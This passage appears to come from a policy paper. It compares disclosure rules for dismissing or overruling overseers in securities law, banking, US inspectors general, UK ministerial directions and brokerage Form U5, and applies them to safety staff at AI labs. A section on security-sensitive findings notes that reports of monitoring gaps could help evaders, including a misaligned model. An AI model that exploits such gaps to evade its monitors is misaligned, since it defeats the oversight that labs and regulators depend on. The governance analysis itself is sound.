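A listed lab that complied fully with Item 5.02 would still reveal little about most of its safety overseers. If OpenAI had been listed in October 2026, the rule would not have required it to report the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. If a head of safety were senior enough to be covered, the lab would have to disclose only that this person had left and when.

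Dissolving a safety team would not usually require a report either. Item 2.05 of Form 8-K requires one when a company lays off staff under a plan that will cost it a material amount. Severance for a small team would rarely be material at a company worth many billions of dollars, and a lab that moves the team's members to other departments pays no severance.

Item 5.02 does not cover Anthropic's trustees either, but formal changes to the trust's powers would be harder to hide. Under Item 5.03, a company must report any amendment to its charter or bylaws that it has not already disclosed in a shareholder voting document. Investors would therefore learn of any amendment that took away the trust's right to elect directors.

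A board could also dissolve its safety committee, remove a director from it, or reject its advice without filing anything under Item 5.02, as long as the committee's members stayed on the board. The disagreement would become reportable only if a director resigned or refused to stand for re-election because of it, and by then the lab would have lost the person who objected.

Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, on codes of ethics, comes closest to covering an overruling. If a company lets its chief executive or a senior finance officer depart from certain parts of its code, it must disclose what it allowed, for whom and when, either on the form or on its website. This includes cases where an executive officer knows of a material breach and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. A lab's safety framework is not a code of ethics in this sense, so a company would not normally have to report that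 its chief executive had released a model in breach of the framework. But the SEC already expects companies to report some exceptions they make for their leaders, even when nobody resigns.

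## Bank risk officers, inspectors general and UK civil servants

The SEC's rules on departures cover a company's auditor, directors and a few top executives. Most safety overseers are employees below that level, and the nearest precedents for them come from banking and government. Under international guidelines, banks should announce when they remove their chief risk officer. A US president must give Congress advance notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside a federal agency. In Britain, a minister who wants to spend public money over the objection of a department's top civil servant must order it in writing, and the government normally publishes the order.

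| Overseer | Event covered | Who learns of the event | Who learns the reasons | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's chief risk officer, under the Basel principles | Removal | The public | The bank's supervisor | No deadline |
| US inspector general | Removal or transfer | Congress | Congress | At least 30 days before |
| Most senior official in a UK department | Overruling | The public, unless the matter is confidential | The public, unless the matter is confidential | Written order before the spending; publication date varies |

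### Risk officers at banks

A chief risk officer checks how much risk a bank's lenders and traders are taking and challenges them if it is too much. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets out what the job should involve. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010 and put more weight on how banks govern risk. The current text is in the committee's *Corporate governance* (2026).

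Under these principles, the risk officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee, can meet them without executives present, and has no responsibility for any business that earns revenue. Only the board or its risk committee should approve a dismissal. If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The same goes for the head of internal audit.

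There is a good case for a bank to disclose a risk officer's departure publicly but give the reasons only to its supervisor. If depositors read that the officer had lost the job after warning of hidden losses, they might withdraw their money before anyone could check the warning. The supervisor can inspect the bank's books and question both sides. But the public learns only that the officer has gone, and has to trust the supervisor to ask why.

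The principles leave some obvious ways around the disclosure. They apply to removals, so a bank that persuades its risk officer to resign could argue that it has nothing to announce. They set no deadline and don't give the officer a right of reply.

They also cover overruling, but the reporting stays inside the bank. If a bank decides to exceed one of its own risk limits, its risk staff should report material exceptions to the board and keep monitoring them. This works because the limit is usually a number, so nobody has to judge whether an objection was serious enough to count.

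The principles are not law. As the Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) explains, each country applies them as its own authorities see fit, and the results differ:

- **European Union.** A 2013 directive bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority add that a significant bank should promptly give its supervisor the main reasons. They don't call for a public announcement.
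- **United Kingdom.** Under a regime that began in 2016, a bank needs regulators' approval before anyone becomes its chief risk officer. When that person leaves, the bank must notify the regulator, normally within seven business days, and say why. A public register then shows that the person no longer holds the post.
- **United States.** Large banks must have a chief risk officer, but a listed bank has to announce the officer's departure on Form 8-K only if the officer is one of the few executives the form covers.

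The British version comes closest to the Basel design, since the regulator learns why someone left and the public can find the person's name and the date. However, the register doesn't show whether the person was dismissed or retired.

Silicon Valley Bank shows what the American approach can miss. Its chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and the bank had no permanent replacement for about eight months. It disclosed these dates in a document for shareholders in early March 2023, days before it failed. The vacancy probably didn't cause the failure, because the bank had already bought most of the bonds that sank it by the start of 2022. But if the bank had announced the vacancy promptly, depositors and investors would have known that a bank with around $200 billion in assets had no permanent head of risk.

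It is difficult to judge how well the private discussions with supervisors work, because outsiders cannot see them. An older British case gives some reason for doubt. In 2004 the bank HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk. Moore said that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS hired its auditor, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG did not uphold Moore's claims, and the regulator, whose board included Crosby at the time, accepted its report.

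The public first heard Moore's account in February 2009, after HBOS had needed a rescue. Crosby denied the allegations but resigned from the regulator. The bank's collapse doesn't prove why it had dismissed Moore, and the case predates the Basel principles. But the supervisor knew about the dispute for years, and this led to no visible change at the bank. Confidential reports are of little use if the regulator isn't willing to doubt the company's version.

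### What a president must tell Congress

Inspectors general work inside the organisations they scrutinise, as safety leads at AI labs do, but they also report to Congress, whereas most safety leads don't report to any outside body.

The President can remove an inspector general for any reason but has to explain the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places this procedure between removal at will and removal only for good cause. Congress required an explanation in the Inspector General Act of 1978, then strengthened the requirement twice. In 2008 it required the President to send the explanation at least 30 days before a removal or transfer. In 2022 it required the explanation to give "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

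Congress made the second change because presidents had complied with the older wording while explaining almost nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* describes how the earlier law required only "the reasons". When President Obama removed Gerald Walpin in 2009, he told Congress that he no longer had the fullest confidence in him, and a federal court found this sufficient.

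President Trump gave a similar explanation in 2020 when he removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, and Steve Linick, the State Department's. According to *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, by the campaign group American Oversight, Atkinson had passed Congress a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Linick was investigating the secretary of state. The official notices mentioned neither the complaint nor the investigation.

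The 2022 law also closed some loopholes. Previously, a president could put an inspector general on leave at once, which made the 30 days' notice of removal meaningless. The law generally requires 15 days' notice before leave, and bars leave during the 30-day period unless the President finds that the inspector general's presence poses a threat. The President may fill a vacancy only with someone from an inspector general's office, and must give notice before replacing the deputy who would otherwise take over. Within 15 days of a removal, the acting inspector general must send Congress a report on the work that was under way.

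The last provision is particularly well designed because it lets Congress judge the motive for a removal without relying on the President's explanation. Congress can compare the date of the removal with the list of open investigations.

Bob Bauer and Jack Goldsmith, two former government lawyers, expected the demand for fuller reasons to have "little if any impact" on removals, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress’s Anti-Removal Power in Action*. They thought it could still help Congress examine a removal and respond.

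The first two uses of the new law, in 2024, partly support this. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024) found that both of President Biden's notices contained more explanation than earlier ones. In March he gave notice that he would remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. Biden again wrote that he lacked the "fullest confidence" in Dickman, but this time the White House added that an official committee that investigates inspectors general had found credible evidence that Dickman abused staff and tried to impede its inquiry. Biden also put him on leave immediately, citing a threat to the government's interests.

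In May, Biden gave notice that he would replace Dickman, the acting inspector general at the Commerce Department. He cited an investigation by a House committee whose Republican chair and senior Democrat had together asked for the change. Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime defender of inspectors general, still complained that the notice lacked detail.

In both cases the explanation was persuasive mainly because it cited an investigation by someone outside the White House. A president's own account of an inspector general's faults would have been harder to trust, however detailed it was.

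### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. AccessWDUN (2025) reported that they included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet agencies, and that each received the same two-sentence email citing unspecified "changing priorities". Officials then cut off their access to devices and buildings. The White House later called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", a description that gave no specific reason for dismissing any one of them.

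New presidents had kept inspectors general in office since 1981, when Ronald Reagan removed all 15 then serving. Reagan later renominated five, which calmed objections in Congress.

Some of the inspectors general dismissed in 2025 had been doing work that affected Trump's allies. American Oversight points out that Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, had recently opened a review of SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, was then advising Trump. The Agriculture Department's inspector general had investigated Neuralink, another Musk company. These cases don't establish a motive, since Trump dismissed nearly all the cabinet agencies' inspectors general at once, and any such group would have had politically awkward cases open. Case-specific reasons for the dismissals might have helped Congress tell whether the investigations played a part.

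Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued in February 2025. Government lawyers replied that the President could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions", because the Act puts the notice requirement and the power of removal in separate sentences (AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*). They also argued that limits on removal infringe the President's constitutional powers.

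That September, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law and that the eight inspectors general "deserved better from their government", but she refused to reinstate them (Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025)). To win reinstatement they had to show irreparable harm, and the Act entitled them to only 30 more days in the job. Reyes wrote that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)). If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the required notice and remove them again a month later.

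Reyes left open whether they should receive back pay and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Trump, ruling that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*).

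The inspectors general's case then resumed. On 20 July Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide it without a trial, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. By then, 18 months after the dismissals, nobody had received any relief.

*Slaughter* does not directly decide whether the notice requirement is constitutional. Requiring a president to explain a removal is a lighter burden than forbidding it, so the requirement has a reasonable chance of surviving. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes a later ruling in which a district judge held that Congress can still protect officials below the level of agency head. The judge relied on an 1886 precedent about officers appointed by department heads. Some inspectors general at smaller agencies fit this description,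 but the President appoints those at the major departments, so the precedent may not protect them.

### What a duty to give reasons is worth when the remedy is weak

The law on inspectors general is weak because breaking it had few consequences for the President. Complying would have required him to give 17 detailed explanations and wait a month. The court treated a breach as depriving each inspector of that month, so any remedy for the missing notice is likely to be small and to reach the inspectors long after their successors have taken over.

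Congress could have made the dismissals politically damaging for Trump. Grassley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin wrote to him asking for the missing notice and reasons, but CBS News reported that, according to Reyes, they had received no answer. By then Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one of them. Days after the dismissals, Lawfare (2025) had predicted that the independence of inspectors general would depend less on their legal protections than on whether Congress defended them, and suggested that Congress was unlikely to do so.

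The duty still had some value. Because the law required a specific document by a specific date, Reyes could find a violation without deciding why Trump had acted. If the law had banned only removals made for bad motives, the inspectors general would have had to prove his motive, which is far harder. A clear violation also gives voters and later Congresses something definite to cite, though it does little for the people who lost their jobs.

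Despite the dismissals, the 2022 wording did produce better explanations from a president who was willing to comply, though it could not compel one who wasn't. Lawmakers have more freedom with a private company, which has no constitutional power to dismiss its staff. They can set fines for a missing report without having to reinstate anybody.

Oversight has weakened since the dismissals. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, found that the average cabinet inspector general's office has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024 (cited in Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The administration was cutting staff across the government, so the dismissals can't account for all of the shrinkage.

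### How a British minister overrules an official

Both of the rules above concern removal. Britain has a procedure for overruling, in which the objecting official keeps the job.

The top civil servant in each government department, usually called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer. This means that the official answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. The official must check significant proposals against four tests in the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*:

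- **Regularity:** whether the department has the legal power and Parliament's authority to spend the money.
- **Propriety:** whether the spending meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects.
- **Value for money:** whether it is a good use of public funds compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** whether the department can carry out the plan properly and on time.

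The Treasury added value for money in the 1990s and feasibility in 2011, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Most directions since 1990 have concerned value for money, which requires more judgement than the legal tests.

An official who thinks a proposal fails must first raise this with the minister, who may change the plan. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. Once the minister gives it, the official carries out the policy, and the minister is responsible for the decision. The official also sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

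This arrangement gives both the official and the minister a reason to put the disagreement in writing. An official who proceeds without a direction may have to defend the spending before a parliamentary committee. Peter Riddell, then the institute's chief executive, told Civil Service World that permanent secretaries want a direction as "protection for them" when that happens. The minister cannot easily avoid the request, because the department will not normally spend the money without an answer. In most of the disputes at AI labs, by contrast, the person who objected gained nothing from putting the objection on record and may have risked their job.

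A direction is also easy to identify, because the accounting officer has requested it in writing and the minister has signed it. Nobody needs to work out afterwards whether the two disagreed or how seriously.

### The Kids Company grant

In June 2015 ministers wanted to give £3 million to Kids Company, a London charity for vulnerable children that was running out of money. Richard Heaton, permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, advised that the grant would not be good value for money and asked for a direction. On 29 June the ministers Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock issued one, ordering him to proceed.

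The government published the direction on 16 July, 17 days later, according to the Institute for Government. That gave critics about two weeks to object, but the government still paid the grant at the end of the month, and the charity closed on 5 August. The institute observed that it was unusual to see an official's warning proved right so soon, partly because the government had often been slow to publish directions. It argued that the government should routinely publish them promptly.

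Heaton's advice looked even better when the charity closed in August 2015 than it does now. Just before the closure, newspapers reported allegations of sexual assault connected with the charity, which police later dropped for lack of evidence. In 2021 a High Court judge found that the charity's rescue plan would probably have succeeded without those allegations. So the ministers may have taken a reasonable risk that went wrong for a reason neither they nor Heaton had foreseen. Because the letters were published, Parliament could at least see what the ministers had known when they took that risk.

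In April 2022, Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's permanent secretary, objected to the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He wrote that he couldn't conclude it would be value for money because there was not enough evidence that it would deter people from crossing the Channel. He did not predict that it would fail. The home secretary directed him in writing to proceed, and the government published both letters within days. Safety staff at AI labs will often be in a similar position, because they will doubt that a model is safe without being able to show that it is dangerous.

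### How often ministers give directions

Ministerial directions are rare. The table combines figures the Treasury gave Parliament (Hansard, 2000) with later counts from the Institute for Government and Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*.

| Period | Directions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1999 | 25 | 2.5 |
| May 2010 to February 2015 | 5 | About 1 |
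| 2018 | 7 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 | 19 |

The early figures are probably too low. Until December 1994, departments had to tell the Treasury only about directions on regularity and propriety, as the prime minister explained in Hansard (1999).

The pandemic caused the jump in 2020. Most of that year's directions concerned support for businesses, and the business secretary alone had six published in June. Officials could not show that emergency schemes designed in weeks would be good value, and ministers decided to go ahead anyway. In other cases, departments needed permission to exceed their spending limits. Few people would read these directions as evidence that ministers were reckless, since a direction given in an emergency can record that the official and the minister both did their jobs properly.

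Someone interpreting a count of overrulings at an AI lab would need to be just as careful. A lab that reported several in a year might be ignoring its safety staff, or it might have staff willing to object and managers willing to put in writing that they overruled them.

### When the government can delay publication

The government has been expected since 2011 to publish every direction unless the matter must stay confidential, according to its online collection, *Ministerial Directions*. Officials and ministers therefore write their letters knowing the public will probably read them.

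If a direction has to stay secret, the accounting officer must send it, with the original request, to the chairs of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, and the Commons committee that covers the department. The officer must also tell them why the matter is confidential and when publication should become possible, according to a Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business.

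This procedure treats secrecy as temporary. The official must give someone outside the government a reason for it and an expected end date, and each committee chair can follow up if the date passes. The same approach could suit a safety dispute about an unfixed security flaw. A company could reasonably keep the dispute quiet until it had repaired the flaw, but not for years afterwards.

Its weak point is that the public can't tell how often the government uses it. In November 2024 the Treasury told Parliament that it had published no directions since that July and would not release information about confidential ones (Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2024)). It refused again in March 2026 when an MP asked whether there had been any (Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check whether departments use confidentiality sparingly without a yearly total,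 which would reveal very little about any single decision.

### Whether officials avoid asking

A low number of directions could mean the system works. The Institute for Government says that ministers who receive a warning about a policy normally choose another option. On this view, the prospect of a published letter affects ministers' decisions mainly in private, during what Riddell called "a long period of vigorous argument".

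It could equally mean that officials keep quiet. A permanent secretary has to work with the minister every day and may want another senior post. In 2016 the National Audit Office reported that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because they thought this would damage their careers. The government published no directions between 2011 and 2014, a period of deep spending cuts and several troubled projects. At least one official probably had serious doubts about a spending decision in those years.

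The available records can't settle the matter. In 1999 the prime minister told Parliament that nobody kept a central record of officials' formal notes of dissent unless they led to a direction, so neither successful warnings nor abandoned ones appear in a central record.

Differences within the United Kingdom suggest that custom has a large effect on how often officials ask for directions. agendaNi's *Ministerial directions* counted 36 directions in Northern Ireland before the pandemic, compared with five in Scotland and one in Wales. Northern Ireland has about a third of Scotland's population, and its ministers probably didn't propose seven times as many doubtful schemes. More likely, officials in Belfast came to treat asking for a direction as normal, while those in Edinburgh and Cardiff settled disputes in other ways. Publication doesn't explain the difference, because Northern Ireland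 began publishing directions routinely only in April 2021, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Ministerial Directions*.

Publishing ministerial directions probably makes them more embarrassing for the minister, which gives an official more leverage when threatening to ask for one. It probably also makes the request a more hostile act, so the official risks more by carrying out the threat.

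Since 2017 the UK government has partly avoided this problem by requiring accounting officers to assess its largest projects against the four tests and publish a summary, whether or not they object. Because the assessment is required anyway, officials can put a doubt on record without starting a quarrel. If they leave out a serious doubt, they may have to explain the omission to Parliament later.

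## Confidentiality when reasons for a dismissal are reported

Labs have a serious objection to any rule requiring them to explain why they dismissed or overruled a safety overseer. The explanation could harm the person it names, give away secrets, or make people inside the company less willing to speak openly. American brokerage firms have had to explain brokers' departures for decades, so their experience shows what these explanations look like. Lawyers raised the concern about openness in 2002, when the SEC proposed that they resign and alert the agency if a company ignored serious wrongdoing.

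### What brokerage firms must write

When a brokerage firm ends a broker's registration, it has 30 days to file Form U5 and must send the broker a copy. The firm has to classify the departure as voluntary, a death, a permitted resignation, a discharge or "other". In *Form U5 Defamation Claims on the Rise at FINRA*, the employment lawyer Gary Lieberman writes that the firm must also explain the reason in its own words, unless the broker left voluntarily or died. The firm must disclose any internal review of the broker for fraud or breaking investment rules, and correct the form if it later learns that something was wrong. Unlike the auditor-change rule, Form U5 requires the firm to state its motive directly.

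The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, keeps the forms in a database that it shares with the SEC and state regulators. A firm that wants to hire a broker must read the latest form. FINRA also publishes much of the database on its BrokerCheck service, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026).

A dismissed safety researcher would be in much the same position as a dismissed broker, an individual who needs another job and may be accused of fraud on the form reporting the dismissal. There are only a few leading AI labs, so a damaging report would quickly reach most of the researcher's likely employers. An auditor that loses a client is less exposed, because it is usually a firm with many other clients, and a disagreement over accounting methods reflects little on anyone's character.

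### How courts divided over defamation

The leading case concerns Chaskie Rosenberg, a Hasidic Jew who worked at a MetLife office in Brooklyn that mainly served other Hasidic Jews. MetLife's audits found that the office was accepting cheques from third parties for customers' life insurance premiums, which can be a sign of money laundering. Rosenberg said that a Jewish free loan society helped some customers pay. MetLife closed the office, moved him to another, and dismissed him in 2003 after a further audit. On Form U5 it wrote that he appeared to have broken company policies, and it mentioned "possible accessory to money laundering violations".

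Rosenberg sued for discrimination and libel. A jury rejected the discrimination claim, but no jury considered the libel claim, because the trial judge held that New York law gave MetLife full immunity. Under full immunity, a broker cannot win damages for defamation even if the firm lied deliberately. A federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the judge had read state law correctly.

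The court said yes, by four votes to two. Judge Graffeo (2007), in *Rosenberg v MetLife, Inc*, reasoned that firms have to file the form, that it can be the first step towards disciplinary action, and that investors need firms to be frank about dishonest brokers. New York already gave the same immunity to people who complained about a lawyer to a bar association. A broker could still ask an arbitrator or a court to erase a defamatory statement.

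Judge Pigott, dissenting, replied that most forms never lead to disciplinary action, and that none had followed in Rosenberg's case. Prospective employers read Form U5, whereas complaints about lawyers stay confidential. Pigott preferred partial immunity, under which a broker must prove malice, meaning that the firm acted out of spite, knew its statement was false, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

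The dissent seems more persuasive. A firm that tells the truth already has a complete defence, and one that makes an honest mistake would win under partial immunity, so full immunity mainly adds protection for firms that lie. Full immunity does save honest firms some legal expense, because a court can dismiss the suit at the outset.

New York's courts still apply the Rosenberg rule, as they did in *Raparthi v Clarke*, but most states give firms only partial immunity. California protects statements the form requires but not those a firm volunteers, according to Ballard Spahr's *Reducing Defamation Risk From FINRA Form U5* (2021). Fifteen states have adopted a model law that grants partial immunity. No state had such a provision in its securities law as of September 2002, according to a Maine Legislature document.

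| State | Firm's protection | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Full | Court decision |
| California | Full for required statements, but not for voluntary ones | Court decisions |
| Illinois, Tennessee and Florida | Partial | Court decisions |
| Fifteen states, including Michigan and Minnesota | Partial | Legislation |

The difference matters most when a broker claims to be a whistleblower. Hunt (1996) described two such cases in *What Level of Protection is Appropriate for Brokerage Firms*, a speech he gave as an SEC commissioner. In one, a broker named Baravati had told his firm and the SEC about fraud in a share offering. The firm dismissed him and wrote on Form U5 that it was investigating him for wrongfully taking money. Arbitrators awarded him compensation and punitive damages. A federal appeals court upheld the award in 1994, finding that Illinois law gave the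 firm only partial immunity. Judge Richard Posner wrote that full immunity would let a firm "blackball a former employee" from much of the industry.

The other broker, Culver, said that Merrill Lynch had fired him for reporting that it had cheated a client, and had then falsely blamed him. A federal court applied New York law and dismissed his defamation claim without considering whether any of this was true. If a lab fired a researcher for warning a regulator, the researcher's chance of clearing their name could likewise depend on which state's law applied.

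### Bland forms and vindictive ones

Hunt described a widespread belief that some firms filed "clean" forms on problem brokers to avoid lawsuits, and recurrent accusations that other firms used the form to punish brokers over unrelated disputes. Public records showed about 55 arbitrated defamation cases since 1989. In slightly more than half, the broker won money or forced a change to the form. That is a small number of cases for so large an industry, but it leaves out any firm that softened its wording after a broker threatened to sue.

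Lieberman reports that such claims rose by 24% between 2019 and 2020, when they were the fourth most common type of dispute within the industry. He advises firms to write as little as the rules allow and to use standard, "coded" phrases. For example, if a firm dismisses a broker for taking too much leave, it could say that the broker broke its leave policy and add "not a compliance or securities related violation". The bland wording works well here because it shows investors that the broker did not cheat anyone and spares the broker further embarrassment.

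Bland wording does more harm when the broker is dangerous. SIFMA's *Form U5 Defamation Claims for Money Damages* (2024), a letter to FINRA from the brokerage industry's trade association, argues that lawsuits encourage firms to make their disclosures "as narrow, limited and bare bones as possible". SIFMA was asking for more protection, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but Lieberman's advice is evidence that lawyers do recommend short, guarded wording.

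Neither source measures how much information firms leave out. If firms omit it mainly because they fear lawsuits, forms from New York should be more detailed than forms from elsewhere, which researchers could check. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because most claims go to arbitrators, who often consider only whether the form was accurate and pay little attention to immunity.

SIFMA proposed replacing the written explanation with a list of tick-boxes and protecting any firm that ticked the right ones. Firms would have less to fear, but readers would lose the details that distinguish one case from another. Stephen Hammerman, a vice chairman of Merrill Lynch, had suggested in the 1990s that an arbitrator settle any dispute over the wording before the form circulated. Hunt thought this might make firms franker, but worried that arbitrators would become responsible for the form's accuracy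 and that brokers would have only about five days to object. In some cases, Lieberman recommends the simpler step of showing the broker the draft. The firm need not accept the broker's changes, but it may find wording that is equally true and less hurtful.

Thirty years after Hunt's speech, regulators have still not settled the question. In March 2026, FINRA asked for comments on whether firms should have further immunity and whether arbitrators should have to find malice before awarding damages. A lab that had to explain a dismissal would face the same pressures as a brokerage firm filing a Form U5, so its explanation would probably be short and cautious, like OpenAI's statement that three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information."

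### When lawyers would have had to resign

The SEC once proposed a way for lawyers to raise an alarm without revealing the reasons behind it. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress told the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies before the agency. A lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive, and then to the board or its independent directors if the response is inadequate. In November 2002 the SEC proposed a further step for cases where the board also failed to act.

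The new step would apply if the lawyer reasonably believed that a violation was under way or imminent and likely to cause substantial financial harm. An outside lawyer would have to resign, tell the SEC within one business day, and disown any document they had helped prepare for the SEC and now thought misleading. An in-house lawyer could keep the job but would also have to disown such documents. The step became known as "noisy withdrawal". In the notice, the lawyer would cite only "professional considerations", which would alert the SEC without repeating anything the client had said in confidence.

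Supporters of the rule thought the duty to warn the board would have little force if the board could ignore the warning. But opponents outnumbered them, according to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003). Several opponents argued that clients would start keeping lawyers out of sensitive meetings, which might lead to more violations because lawyers who knew less could prevent fewer of them. Others said that the SEC had no authority to impose the rule, or that it would conflict with state ethics rules or foreign law.

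The SEC responded with an alternative in early 2003. The lawyer would still have to resign, but only after concluding there was substantial evidence of a violation. The company, not the lawyer, would report the resignation publicly on Form 8-K within two business days. If it failed to, the lawyer could tell the SEC. The SEC also asked whether a committee of independent directors should be able to withhold the report if it found that the lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since dealt with the problem.

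The Association of the Bar of the City of New York still objected. Its *Comment to File No. S7-45-02* (2003) argued that clients would come to see their lawyer as a potential adversary no matter who sent the report, and that employees would speak less freely in internal investigations if they thought the company's lawyers might become informants. The association thought a public filing was in one respect worse than a private notice to the SEC, because investors would "sell now, ask questions later" before the company could explain itself. It added that two days were far too few for independent directors to investigate a complex dispute.

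The association also rejected any comparison with auditors. It argued that investors need to know when an auditor resigns because they rely on the auditor's report, whereas the public does not rely on a lawyer's private advice. Safety overseers do some work of each kind. A lab that publishes its safety tests invites the public to rely on the people who ran them, but a safety lead's private advice to executives to delay a model looks more like a lawyer's work.

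In January 2003, the SEC adopted the duty for lawyers to report problems inside the company, but it adopted neither version of the proposal for reporting them outside. Halper, Hogan and Magid (2022) report in *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* that, as of June 2022, the SEC had never brought a case under the internal duty. SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee had called for tougher standards that March. Halper and colleagues doubted that the SEC still had the power to set them, because Congress had given it only 180 days to make these rules.

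So nobody knows whether clients would have stopped confiding in their lawyers. The prediction that they would came largely from lawyers, who would have had the unpleasant duty themselves. The SEC expected only about ten notices a year from roughly 18,200 companies, though even rare notices could make many clients more careful.

The argument is probably weaker for safety overseers. A company can often choose not to consult a lawyer, but a lab needs somebody to test its models before it can publish the risk assessments that state law requires. It cannot withhold information from all its safety staff, though it could keep them out of the meetings where executives decide whether to release a model.

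### Trade secrets

Confidentiality at an AI lab protects several interests, but none of them gives the lab much reason to hide that a director or head of safety has gone, since colleagues and competitors will soon know anyway. These interests matter much more when the lab has to explain why the person has gone.

An honest explanation of a safety dispute may have to describe an unreleased product. Suppose a safety lead objected that a new training method made a model's reasoning impossible to follow. The lab could hardly explain the dispute without revealing to competitors that the method existed. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that even fairly dry facts about a lab's internal models could reveal a training run long before release. News that a lab was devoting much more computing power to its own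 research might also push rivals to go faster.

These risks are plausible, but Charnock and colleagues infer them from what the information would reveal and do not document actual losses. They also note that labs already disclose a lot voluntarily. For instance, Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it.

A lab can usually protect a trade secret by publishing a summary or, as under SB 53, redacting the sensitive parts. It could say that the safety lead objected because tests for biological risks were unfinished, and competitors would learn nothing about how it built the model. But the lab might also redact whatever is merely embarrassing, so someone outside the lab has to be able to check the full version. Delaying the report until the model's release would also protect the secret, but the public would learn of the objection too late to influence the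 decision.

### Security-sensitive findings

Some findings would be dangerous to publish even if no competitor cared about them. If an overseer resigned because the lab's monitoring missed a particular kind of activity, an accurate report would help anyone who wanted to evade that monitoring. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use the information too. Redaction may not be enough, because attackers can still infer from a heavily redacted report that there is a weakness to look for.

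The evidence for this concern is good. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. British and American government testers have also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. These cases show that labs' defences contain flaws, and that a lab can let outsiders examine those flaws without publishing them first.

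A confidential report to a regulator therefore suits security findings better than redaction. The lab could announce the removal and give the regulator the reasons, as the Basel principles recommend for bank risk officers, then publish more once it had fixed the problem. The regulator would need staff who understood the findings and secure systems to store them, since a collection of several labs' weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies. A publication delay with no end date could easily become permanent, because labs may never completely fix some weaknesses.

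### Employee privacy and legal privilege

A safety lead may leave because of illness, a harassment complaint or poor work. Publishing the true reason could do that person lasting harm without teaching the public anything about the lab's models. Baravati's case shows that a company may also have a motive to give a false reason, which could end a career.

The simplest protection is to publish personal reasons only with the overseer's consent. But a lab could make severance pay depend on the overseer refusing, much as OpenAI used employees' equity to keep them quiet under its old exit agreements. The consent requirement is therefore safer if it covers only personal details, so that nobody can use it to hide the removal itself.

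The lab may also be afraid to write anything informative in case it is sued for defamation. Partial immunity would protect it if it made an honest mistake, but it would still have to defend some weak claims, and some people it had maliciously defamed would be unable to prove malice or afford to sue. Full immunity would be a poor choice because a lab that has just dismissed a critic has an obvious reason to discredit them. The overseer's response letter also needs protection, because the overseer usually has far less money for lawyers and would otherwise have to write more cautiously than the lab.

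Reporting the reasons for a dismissal can also put legal privilege at risk, which keeps a client's confidential discussions with its lawyers out of court. A lab may ask lawyers to investigate before it dismisses someone. If the lab publishes their conclusions, an opponent in a later lawsuit may argue that it has given up the privilege over the rest of their work. Musk's lawyers made a similar complaint about OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review. The SEC anticipated the issue in 2003, when it asked whether companies should report only a lawyer's resignation and not the circumstances.

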